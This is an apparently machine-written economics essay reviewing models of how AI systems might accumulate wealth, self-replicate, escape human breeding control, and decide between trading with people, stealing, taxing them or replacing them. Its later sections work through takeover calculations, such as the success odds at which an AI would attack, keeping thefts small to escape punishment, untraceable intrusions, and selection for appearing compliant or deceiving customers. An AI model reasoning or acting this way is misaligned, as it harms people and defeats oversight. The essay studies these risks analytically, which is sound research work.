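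Mohseni's θ changes only if somebody, or the AI itself, changes it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how competition among AI systems could raise it. Copies of one AI share software and often hardware, so a single fault can disable many of them, and people then decide which systems to restore. Helpfulness slows an AI's growth in normal times, but if people favour systems that have helped them, it also improves the AI's chances of being restored after a failure. Natural selection can then favour some helpfulness even though no AI intends it.

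Depending on people for restoration gives helpful AI systems no advantage if people restore unhelpful ones just as readily. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort and benefits everyone, so each person would rather leave it to others. The advantage of being helpful also shrinks when AI systems learn to restore themselves, or when there are so many of them that people can restore only a few.

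Lo and Zhao find that AI systems' dependence on people gives people some protection, even when it doesn't make the systems helpful enough for human numbers to grow. If AI systems can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population can restore fewer of them. The AI population then shrinks after each failure and does people less harm, so it can't drive their numbers to zero. This protection ends once AI systems can grow without people. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity harms people, so their model is little help in judging how likely such harm is, but it gives a clear reason why Korinek's third condition could gradually weaken without anybody deciding to end it.

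### Whether an economy needs human buyers

Many people think workers have a further protection, because companies need customers and customers need wages. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Reich (2026) complains that AI developers in the San Francisco Bay Area cannot answer the title's question. In *If AI Steals Our Jobs, Who'll Be Left to Buy Stuff?*, the economists Pant and Huria (2026) find the same point reassuring for workers, arguing that "only labour consumes".

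Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs people to provide demand. At the machine maximum, four machines produce four units and use four units, so nothing goes unsold. For example, a power company could sell electricity to a data centre, the data centre could sell designs to a chip factory, and the factory could sell chips to both of the others. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" could function without people.

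Businesses buy a great deal from one another, but today that spending ultimately depends on people, because investors hope to sell something to them. An AI that wanted compute for its own purposes would not need human customers. It might measure the economy by the prices of chips and energy rather than food and rent. Korinek observes that the goods machines use have been getting cheaper faster than the goods people use, so the same economy grows faster by that measure. Korinek estimated that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates in the decade before 2019, while the human economy had almost stagnated.

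Imas (2026), in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, examines the case for human demand more sympathetically. He begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, who each want only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, and everyone may be better off. Once machines pick the coconuts too, the workers have no income. The owners still want only 200 items a day, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle.

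To turn the parable into a model, Imas supposes that workers spend 90% of each extra dollar they earn and owners only 20%. Before AI, workers receive 60% of income, so an average of 62 cents of each dollar goes on consumption. There is also a baseline of 38 units of consumption that doesn't depend on income. Output has to equal spending:

Y = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5% and prices by 30%. Lower prices raise baseline consumption only to 40, because people already have most of what they want, while average spending falls to 23.5 cents per dollar:

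Y = 40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

Output falls by almost 48%, even though the economy could produce far more than before. With these numbers, output would begin to fall once workers' share dropped below about 57%. The model can therefore produce a slump without mass unemployment, but only if owners save most of their income and never invest it, which Imas acknowledges is a strong assumption.

When the model includes investment, the owners' savings would normally push interest rates down until someone borrowed the money to build something. Imas finds that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half to prevent a slump. If interest rates can't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about 37.

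He also describes a slower process, modelled in *Robots Are Us* by Benzell and colleagues. Young people save for retirement out of their wages, and these savings pay for the country's capital. When durable software replaces programmers, wages fall, so the next generation saves less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and later falls to 4.2% below where it started, with 65% less capital. If people save a much larger share of their wages, the same technology makes later generations permanently better off.

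Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. He expects automation to be gradual, rich people to find new things to want, and governments to respond before output falls. A fund that paid every citizen a dividend would also keep up demand.

None of this protects people from an AI that owns the machines. The island's economy shrinks because its owners are full after ten coconuts. An AI owner that wanted more compute might use the idle capacity to make more machines from the island's wood and metal, or to replace the coconut trees with solar panels. Total demand would then stay high, but the workers would be no better off.

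### Buying from a seller that never buys back

In Imas's model, people stop buying because they have no money. In two models from 2026, people with money might still choose not to spend it on AI services. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, assume that the total amount of money is constant and that everyone always spends a fixed fraction of their money on each seller, possibly including themselves. A buyer's long-run benefit depends on how much a dollar buys and how often dollars return to the buyer.

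Suppose two traders spend all their money on each other's goods, which give them a benefit of 15 per dollar. Each holds half of the money on average, so each gets 7.5 per round for every dollar in circulation. If one of them made the goods at home instead, at a benefit of only 10 per dollar, the other would keep buying from it until the home producer held all the money and got 10 per round. Trade is stable only if each trader gets at least twice as much from the other's goods as from its own. The condition is this strict partly because the traders spend fixed fractions of their money, whereas a real customer who saw money flowing only one way would stop buying.

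Cai and colleagues then consider two people and two powerful AI systems. Every buyer gets more from either AI than from either person, so the AI systems never buy from people, and money that people spend on AI services never returns to them. As a result, in every equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own spending), the people trade only with each other, and the AI systems contribute nothing to human welfare, however good their services are.

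Another of their examples shows that a small change in what a seller offers can reverse such results. A buyer chooses between a seller who offers a benefit of 9.8 per dollar and one who offers 1. The better seller returns only 1% of its money to the buyer in each round, while the worse one returns half. The buyer does best by spending everything with the worse seller, because it then holds 27% of all money instead of less than 3%. But its long-run benefit is only slightly higher, at 0.274 rather than 0.271, so the choice would reverse if the better seller offered 9.9.

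*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed fractions and lets traders weigh present benefits against future ones. The model has two people, H1 and H2, one AI, and a single unit of wealth that passes from buyer to seller. Only the holder of the unit can buy anything or do a job for itself.

| Holder of the unit | Buys from H1 | Buys from H2 | Buys from the AI |
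|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | – | 5 | 100 |
| H2 | 100 | – | 80 |
| AI | 30 | 30 | 1,000 (does the job itself) |

The AI always does its own work, because 1,000 is more than 30. If H1 buys from the AI, H1 gets 100 once and never sees the unit again. If H1 buys from H2, who then buys from H1, the unit comes back every second period. Let γ be the value today of one unit of benefit next period. Buying from H2 is then worth

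5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + … = 5 / (1 − γ²)

H1 gets more than 100 by trading with H2 only if γ is above about 0.975. If γ is 0.9, H1 gets 26 from that trade and does better to take the AI's 100. If γ is 0.98, H1 gets 126 and does better to avoid the AI. A discount of 2.5% per period is ordinary if a period is a year, but only a rather impatient person would discount the future that much every month. H1 therefore has more reason to avoid the AI when money circulates quickly.

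H2 never faces this choice, because H1's services are worth 100 to H2 and the AI's only 80. Yang and colleagues' equilibrium, in which both people avoid the AI, therefore depends on H1's patience. If H1 is impatient, with γ at 0.9, H1 gains 74 by buying from the AI, while H2 loses future purchases worth 474. H1 has no reason to consider that loss. For the same reason, a town's shops can close even though most residents would rather keep them.

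These models probably overstate the harm from money flowing to an AI. If people's money drained away, prices among them would fall, so the remaining money would buy more, or a central bank could issue more. An AI that wanted nothing from people would also have no reason to accept their money. If it did accept the money, it would presumably do so to buy something people owned.

Yang and colleagues' example makes more sense if the unit of wealth is land or a power station, since H1 can do nothing without it and the AI gets 1,000 from it every period. H1 could sell a field once for AI services worth 100, or keep it and trade with H2 for 5 every second period. The model doesn't include renting the field to the AI. The AI would gain enough from the land to provide some service every period in return for its use, and H1 would still own the field, as people do at Korinek's human maximum.

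## How machines could gain resources by saving and reproducing

An AI that rented a field could save part of its earnings and later buy a field. If AI systems kept doing this, and the law let them own what they bought, much of the world's land, factories and chips could pass to them through ordinary sales. An AI would probably have to make its first purchase from early profits, before competition from copies cut its pay to its running costs. But even a small stake can grow large if its owner reinvests the income.

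### The arithmetic of reinvestment

Suppose AI systems own 0.1% of all wealth and their holdings grow 20% a year, while everyone else's grow 5%. The ratio of AI wealth to other wealth starts at 1 to 999 and rises by a factor of 1.20/1.05 each year. The two are equal after

n = ln(999) / ln(1.20/1.05) ≈ 52 years

| Year | AI systems' share of wealth | Growth of total wealth that year |
|---|---|---|
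| 0 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 40 | 17% | 7.6% |
| 52 | 51% | 12.6% |
| 70 | 92% | 18.8% |

Almost nobody would notice the AI systems' growing share of wealth for a generation. Everyone else would get richer too, owning nearly 13 times as much by year 52 as at the start. The gap between the growth rates matters far more than the size of the initial stake. If AI systems started with 1% of wealth, they would reach half in 34 years instead of 52. If they started with the original stake but their holdings grew 7% a year instead of 20%, they would take 366 years.

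A gap this wide could open even if AI systems were no better at investing than people, because holdings grow at the rate of return multiplied by the share of income the owner reinvests. If every investment earned 20% a year, an AI that reinvested everything would grow its holdings at 20%, while people who spent three quarters of their income would grow theirs at 5%. People spend money on food, children and retirement, and their heirs often spend what they inherit. An AI has upkeep too, but that is a business cost, already subtracted from its profit. Whatever it eventually wanted to do with its wealth, it could usually do more by waiting, because at 20% a year its budget would double in four years.

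Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that differences in saving could one day decide who owns nearly everything. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As people accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. If machines can do the worker's job, accumulating capital no longer lowers its returns in this way. Nearly all wealth would then gradually pass to those who start richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

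Trammell and Patel are writing about rich families and charitable trusts, but most of their description fits an AI fairly well. An AI need not die or divide its estate, and they note that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than a person. An AI's main disadvantage is that it starts with no wealth. A reader commenting on the essay predicts that AI systems would overcome this, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems would know more about them than human investors.

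Taking the right amount of risk matters because a high average return doesn't guarantee growth. Suppose an investment is equally likely each year to double or to lose 60%, an average gain of 20%. After one good year and one bad one, an investor who stakes everything each year has 80% of the original sum, while one who stakes a third and keeps the rest in cash has 107%. The second investor is following the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect investors who roughly follow this rule to end up with almost all the wealth, other things being equal.

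### Whether returns would hold up

The 52-year figure assumes that the whole economy will eventually grow almost 20% a year, as the last column of the table shows. Otherwise, AI systems' holdings could not keep growing 20% a year once they owned most of the wealth.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital could grow so fast without limit. However many machines already existed, each new one would have to earn enough to cover its own loss of value and the return savers want for waiting. Albrecht suggests that machines lose 30% of their value a year, mostly because better chips make old ones obsolete, and that savers want 3%. Land or anything else that stayed scarce would eventually push returns below the combined 33%. Capital's share of income might then rise to 70% or 80% and stop there.

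This objection is strong against the claim that labour's share must fall to zero, but weaker against the claim that ownership would shift. An AI that wanted compute rather than money would lose less from obsolescence than Albrecht's figure suggests. If the price of a given amount of compute falls 30% a year, old chips lose 30% of their value, but each new dollar buys 43% more compute. The AI would also keep saving after ordinary people stopped. Suppose returns settled at 3% after wear and tear, just enough to persuade most owners to keep what they had and spend the income. An AI that reinvested its 3% would still go from 0.1% of wealth to half, though this would take about 234 years.

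Governments could close the gap sooner. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital and also discuss minimum spending rules, like the one that makes American foundations spend 5% of their assets each year. In the first example, a 5% rule would only delay the halfway point from year 52 to year 84. Equal growth would require an annual tax of 12.5% on AI holdings. Albrecht objects that savers respond to such taxes by saving less, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. An AI with nothing it would rather buy might not save less, but it might move its factories abroad, and Trammell and Patel expect governments to struggle to agree on a common tax.

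### Factories that build factories

An AI that owned factories could also use them to make more factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts with the example of a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. It would earn back its cost in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and idle time. It also assumes that the robot's work sells at the human wage. If competition among robots cut that price to $3 an hour, the robot would take more than a year to earn back its cost.

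Robots can't multiply as fast as they earn money, because each new one needs steel, motors, a factory and a power supply. Binder accounts for these needs using the official American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that robots and chips replace all the workers, then uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the economy's maximum growth rate. Binder's longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, repeats the calculation with production methods better suited to robots.

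| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, 2017 methods | About a year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Nearer two years than one |
| Methods adapted to robots | Four to eight months |

*The Industrial Explosion*, a separate analysis, also finds that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology. By comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. The analysis predicts an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and physical output rises about tenfold, because workers become more productive, organisations are better run and more people do manual jobs.

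Binder has a good explanation for why these rates look implausibly high beside the growth of any real economy. People now consume about four fifths of what they produce because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Robots could staff them, so more output could go into building factories. The economy still can't grow faster than its slowest essential industry can replace its own capital and the inputs it uses. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

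The first investment could be fairly small. Suppose the existing economy put 5% of its output each year into a machine sector that doubled annually and reinvested everything. With simple compounding, the sector's output would match the rest of the economy's in a little over four years. At 1% a year, this would take less than seven years.

Fast growth doesn't by itself move wealth from people to machines, because people could own the robot factories. But their share of total wealth would shrink if they spent more of their output than AI systems did. Suppose people reinvested half their output and their holdings doubled every 20 months, while AI systems reinvested everything and doubled theirs every 12 months. AI systems that began with 0.1% of all wealth would own half of it after 25 years. Human holdings would also have doubled 15 times by then, to about 33,000 times their original size.

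No economy on Earth could grow that much, so land and energy would run short first. As in Korinek's model, people's prospects would then depend on how much land they still owned. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5% of world income today and expect that share to approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the planet. A patient AI would therefore have reason to buy land early. Pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre, so the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres.

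### What machine industry still needs from people

All the doubling times assume that machines can already do every job in the supply chain. Chip fabrication may be the hardest to take over. The most advanced chips require lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which depends on specialised suppliers and sends engineers to maintain them. Mining makes up only about 1% of economic output, so Binder expects even large increases in its cost to slow growth very little. But a robot industry would need mined materials, and people still drill, blast and repair machinery underground. Repairs elsewhere are harder to automate than assembly, because each breakdown is a little different.

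Binder thinks robots mainly need better control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines under competent control can do skilled physical work. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are still far from being able to service a chip factory.

Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of people. This is a good reason to think that a few human jobs would not slow growth much, provided people could learn them. Those jobs could still give the people doing them a lot of bargaining power, because technicians can ask for a great deal if a factory stops without them, however small their share of the work. But an AI that needed a few million technicians would have reason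 to look after only those people, not the rest of the world's eight billion.

Dependence could end by degrees, as robots learned one repair after another, and its benefits to people might disappear well before the last repair. The model of restoration by Lo and Zhao gives an idea of how early that could happen. If people restore only systems that have helped them, and give no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that natural selection favours is

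f = p/c − (1 − p) × R

p is the chance of a widespread failure in each generation of AI systems, c is the share of its resources that an AI gives up by helping, and R is its ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it. A negative result means no helpfulness at all. With p at 2% and c at 10%, selection favours helpfulness 20% of the time when R is zero. The figure reaches zero when R is only about 0.2. AI systems that could do a fifth of the restoring that people can do would, in this model, no longer gain from being useful to them.

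### Software that favours its own copies

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems reproduce at different rates because of how people treat them. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether an ordinary competitive market would limit such reproduction. Their economy has two inputs, hardware and a fixed supply of electricity. Output can become consumption goods for people or more hardware, and the software on each machine determines the split. A machine of type h makes h copies of itself, including its software, and turns the rest of its output into consumption goods. People can't alter the software, but they own the firms and electricity and decide how much power each machine gets.

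For example, let H machines sharing one unit of electricity produce

Y = 4H / (1 + H)

and let each machine wear out after one period. People consume whatever is left after replacing the machines, Y − H, which is largest when H = 1. The single machine then makes two units of output, one to replace itself and one for people to consume. With three machines, output is 3, all of it goes into replacing the machines, and people get nothing.

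Now suppose a copying error creates some machines that make 1.1 copies of themselves and only 0.9 units of consumption goods. If any machine sells for the same price as a unit of consumption goods, owners lose nothing by running the altered machines. The altered machines grow in number by 10% each generation, while the standard machines only replace themselves. This growth follows the same arithmetic as reinvestment, because the altered machines' software saves slightly more than its rivals.

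The market can stop this if buyers can see exactly what software each machine runs. Suppose buyers recognise the new machines and pay nothing for them. Running one then yields goods worth 0.9 but costs 1 in electricity, so firms leave it unplugged. Ely and Szentes prove that every market equilibrium with fully transparent software is efficient, and that some of these equilibria can keep out all such invaders. Transparency isn't enough on its own, because an equilibrium in which every machine has the same price is efficient but open to invasion. Buyers must also pay less for machines that copy themselves too much.

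If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, machines that copy themselves excessively get the same price and the same electricity as the others, so they spread. Each machine's share of electricity falls as the number of machines rises. In the only stable equilibrium, machines use all their output to replace themselves and humans consume nothing. A machine with a different strategy can't do better, because it gets too little electricity to make more than one copy of itself.

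### Why a little opacity is enough

Between these extremes, buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies each machine has made. The signal equals the true number plus an error between −a and a. Standard machines make one copy, so their signals never exceed 1 + a. The market might be as strict as possible and scrap every copy whose maker's signal is higher. A machine that makes 1 + ε copies then leaves, on average,

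(1 + ε) × (1 − d)

surviving copies, where d is the chance that the signal gives it away. This happens only when the error is within ε of its maximum. Ely and Szentes assume that the likelihood of an error falls smoothly to zero at the maximum, so as ε shrinks, d shrinks faster. If the likelihood falls in a straight line on either side of zero, d is ε²/(2a²) for small ε. With a = 0.1, the results are:

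| Extra copies (ε) | Chance of detection (d) | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |

Halving the deviation ε halves the advantage but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter, so the advantage of a small enough deviation always outweighs the risk. Ely and Szentes conclude that the efficient equilibrium is unstable however precise the signals are, and that the only stable equilibrium leaves people with nothing.

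The proof doesn't cover how long this would take, and precise signals make it very slow. In the example, the most successful invaders gain about 0.5% a generation and need about 1,400 generations to grow from one machine in a thousand to half the population. If the errors in the signals were a tenth as large, they would need about 138,000 generations. Buyers could reduce errors by a similar amount by averaging the signals of a hundred related machines.

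The result also depends on how errors and software vary. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, d would be five times ε, and scrapping the flagged machines would keep every invader out. The same policy would work in the table's example if every software error changed the number of copies by at least 2%. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on the market to detect slight self-favouring, but it is a poor forecast of an economy without people.

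### Breeders and escapees

People in Ely and Szentes's model can unplug a machine but can't choose what software its successors run. Today's chips leave the factory without an AI on them, and people decide which models to install. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) compare AI developers to breeders for this reason. Natural selection tends to favour selfishness when organisms reproduce on their own, but a breeder decides which animals reproduce. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry gives the example of dog owners, who kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision, but they see no such unsupervised competition among present systems.

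In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels replied that human control might not last. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the researchers warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help AI systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, but developers are breeding AI systems for intelligence, which may help the systems deceive people. An escaped system would not have to be very intelligent to do harm, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

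They also object that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, because nobody will understand how they work inside. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is reassuring about obvious faults such as biting, but Ely and Szentes's result concerns faults too small for the breeder to notice. A breeder might not even object to a dog that had slightly more puppies than average.

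Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. That seems too strong, since companies choose which models to copy and develop further partly by what customers pay for. A model could therefore spread by wrongly convincing customers that it had done a good job. AI is also playing a growing part in building its successors. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, so existing models might be able to influence later ones, even though people still choose which to release.

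An experiment shows that breeding AI agents for profit can easily select for traits nobody wants. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 AI agents that differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer. In one market, agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote, but nothing for wrong answers. New agents, with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' instructions, replaced those that ran out of money. Over 25 rounds, average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In another market, which fined agents for mistakes and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%.

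The agents knew nothing about the payments and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned this. Agents that wrote less reasoning survived longer but made more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. A third set of populations, in which the researchers removed agents at random, showed no statistically significant change in accuracy or reasoning length.

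Pilgrim and colleagues built reproduction into their experiment, so it is evidence about breeding rather than escape. It supports Müller and colleagues' worry that choosing one trait can change another, but the second market also supports Boudry and Friederich, because the breeder got accuracy by paying for it. Few real customers would keep paying for answers that were 90% wrong, but the difficult cases are those where customers can't check the work.

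Lo and Zhao find that stricter control can backfire when people judge AI behaviour imperfectly. Selection then favours real compliance only if penalties are strong enough to discourage selfishness but not so strong that appearing compliant or evading control gives AI a greater advantage. If people later remove the restrictions, the good behaviour gradually disappears unless something else rewards it.

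Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides largely agree about what to prevent. They disagree about how close such agents are. For now, Boudry and Friederich describe the situation better, because AI companies control the chips their models run on. But their argument depends on that control. Without having escaped from anyone, an AI that saved its earnings and bought its own data centre could decide how many copies of itself to run there.

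## When a stronger party trades and when it takes

An AI with its own data centre could buy a second one or try to seize someone else's. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model would do whichever brought in more resources, but the model includes no one who might successfully resist. Real attempts at seizure can fail, and an AI that failed might lose its customers, its hardware or both. Its choice would therefore depend on its chance of success and on how well it was already doing without seizing anything.

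### How likely success has to be

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed comparing what an AI could expect from cooperation with what it could expect from successful and failed aggression. Let C, S and F be the AI's utility from cooperation, success and failure, and let p be its chance of success. Aggression has the higher expected utility when

pS + (1 − p)F > C

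which is the same as

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

Suppose cooperation would give an AI 1% of all resources, success would give it everything, and failure would leave it with nothing. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, C is 0.01 and S is 1, so the AI should fight if its chance of success is above 1%. If its utility rises with the square root of its resources, C is 0.1 and the threshold is 10%. In the second case, each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the one before, so a small but safe share is more attractive relative to a gamble.

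| Share from cooperation | Threshold, proportional utility | Threshold, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |

Shulman argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so, because such an AI is less likely to win and has less reason to try. The table supports this only partly, since an AI with proportional utility and a 1% share would gamble on even a 2% chance of victory.

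Shulman suggests that developers who can't make AI systems reliably safe could at least build ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. An AI that wants only 1% of resources gains as much from cooperation as from victory, so S equals C and the threshold is 100%. But if the AI saw a 5% chance that people would break the agreement and leave it with nothing, its threshold would drop to 95%, which is still high.

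Shulman also suggests that people commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI would gain from cooperation and from successful aggression. They could offer it a larger share, as the lower rows of the table show, or make victory worth less. If they could destroy half of all resources before losing, the thresholds for an AI with a 1% share would rise from 1% to 2% and from 10% to 14%. Offering a larger share raises the thresholds more in this example, but people would have to give up that share even if the AI never meant to attack.

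Mercy towards a defeated AI lowers the threshold. If people let it keep half of its original 1%, the threshold falls to about 0.5% with proportional utility and 3% with square-root utility. The threshold also falls if the AI doesn't expect cooperation to last. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next month would have little to lose by fighting now, however generously the developer treated it today.

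### When long odds look attractive

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that the AI in the hamburger and cat video example would try to seize the person's energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. The threshold formula gives one in 1,000, because the AI would be risking a trade worth 1,000 joules to gain a million. The essay also argues that the AI would accept an even lower chance of success if it became more efficient or if the world lasted longer than a day.

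The point about efficiency is right. If the AI needed half as much energy for everything it made, trade would save it only 500 joules, and the threshold would fall to one in 2,000. The point about time holds only for one-time losses, such as damage that the AI must repair after a failed attempt. If failure ended trade for good, the value of the lost trade would grow with time as fast as the prize, and the threshold would not change.

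The size of the productivity gap matters much less once the AI has something to lose. Suppose it already has a million joules a day, as much as the person, and would lose all of it if it failed. Cooperation is then worth 1,001,000 joules a day and success 2,000,000, so the AI needs a slightly better than even chance of success. If it has ten million joules a day, it needs a chance of about 91%. The person wastes just as much energy as before, but the amount the AI could gain is now small compared with what it already has.

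A small chance of success is therefore attractive mainly to an AI that would lose little by failing. This could be an AI that owned nothing, or one that could try to break into a computer network without anyone tracing the attempt. An AI would have much less reason to launch an open attack that exposed its data centres.

### Four games about zinc

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what would restrain a superintelligence that cared nothing for human welfare. In his example, people own zinc that the AI wants for making paperclips. He describes four games, each giving people less power over the AI than the one before. He ranks the payoffs without giving them values, so the numbers below are illustrations.

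**Credible sanctions.** The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and a government then chooses whether to punish a theft. Suppose the AI gets 10 from trade, 30 from an unpunished theft and −20 from a punished one, in which the government takes back the zinc and, for example, caps the AI's electricity. People lose 25 if a theft goes unpunished. If they would lose only 5 by punishing it, they will punish, and the AI, which can foresee this, buys the zinc. If they would lose 40 by punishing it, they will tolerate the theft, so the AI steals.

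In Thompson's game, the AI knows for certain whether people will punish it. A real thief might get away, and by the same threshold formula, the AI would steal with these payoffs if it had more than a 60% chance of escaping punishment. It could also keep each theft small. If people lost 4 to each of ten thefts, they would be worse off than if they lost 25 to one, but they wouldn't punish any of the ten because they would lose 5 by doing so. People might punish small thefts anyway to discourage later ones, but the game leaves this out because each side moves only once.

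**Rival AIs.** The AI is now too strong for any government to punish, but other AIs of equal strength control neighbouring areas. It can steal everything, in which case people move part of their zinc production to a rival's area, or it can skim, taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what the AI gets from stealing everything in the first period, s what it gets in each later period after people have left, and T what it gets from skimming in each period. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T, and T larger than s. Trade pays the AI least of all, so it never trades. It skims if

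δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is its discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit next period. The left side is the later income that stealing would cost it, and the right side is the extra it would gain at once.

People will leave only if they expect to lose less under the rival. Thompson suggests a rival might be kinder or need less zinc. The miners' bargaining power also depends on what they can take with them. They can move some of their equipment, but not the ore or the land. An AI that mainly wanted the miners' work would have reason to keep them, while one that mainly wanted their land might prefer that they leave.

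Under **a lone ruler**, people have nowhere else to go, perhaps because the AIs have agreed not to compete or because one of them dominates the rest. The ruler can steal everything, which leaves people little reason to produce much, or it can tax them and leave enough to make production worthwhile. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who called such a ruler's stake in its subjects' output an "encompassing interest".

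Suppose the mines produce 100 a period when people can keep 40 of it, and only 20 once they expect to lose everything. Stealing brings the AI 100 in the first period and 20 in each later one, while taxing brings it 60 every time. The condition for taxing is the same as the one for skimming:

δ × (100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60, so δ ≥ 0.5

At a discount factor of 0.5, taxing and stealing are both worth 120 in today's terms. At 0.9, taxing is worth 600 and stealing 280. At 0.2, taxing is worth 75 and stealing 105.

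Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But it could still lose power. A ruler that valued next year at 95% of this year, but saw an even chance of losing power in the meantime, would in effect have a discount factor of 0.475, which is low enough that it would steal. Fear of a rival or a rebellion could therefore make a patient AI behave as badly as an impatient one.

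Thompson accepts that a secure AI ruler might enslave people, and says it would then give them food, education and medical care to the extent that this raised their output. He also thinks such a ruler might limit its own power, for example by capping the tax rate, if people would produce enough extra zinc in return.

In the last game, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future tax income to protect. People move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, the AI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they promise to make later. Thompson adapted this game from work by the economist Peter Leeson on traders who dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

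Suppose the zinc that people would sell is worth 50 to the AI, and it could get 40 by ignoring them and doing something else. It has to wait for the zinc, so it pays in advance only if

β × 50 ≥ 40, so β ≥ 0.8

where β is its discount factor for the wait. People keep their promise, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. With a more impatient AI, they would live at subsistence level but nobody would rob them.

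Goods that don't exist yet are hard to steal, but the game ends when people hand over the zinc, so it leaves out the possibility that the AI then takes back what it gave them. People would be safer accepting something they could use up at once, such as medical treatment. They would also have to hold back production together, because Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, competition leaves each group with only what it would get without a deal. The AI could then give very little in advance, however much it needed zinc.

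### Replacing the taxpayers

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This omits an option that a powerful AI would probably have, which is to run the mines with machines instead of people.

Suppose machines also produce 100 a period from the same mines, but use up only 20 in electricity and repairs, while people keep 40. The machines then bring the AI 80 a period, compared with 60 from taxing people. They don't have to be better miners than people, only cheaper to maintain. Suppose also that the AI takes the 100 in the first period, spends 200 on the machines and starts using them in the second. In today's terms, its three policies are worth:

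| Discount factor | Steal | Tax | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 86 | −66 |
| 0.7 | 147 | 200 | 87 |
| 0.95 | 480 | 1,200 | 1,420 |

The impatient AI steals and the moderately patient one taxes, as Thompson expects. The most patient one replaces people with machines, because it is willing to wait for the machines to repay their cost. With these numbers, the AI switches from taxing to replacing at a discount factor of about 0.89.

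In general, let R be what machines bring in each period and K the one-off cost of installing them. Replacing people beats taxing them when

K < 40 + δ × (R − 60) / (1 − δ)

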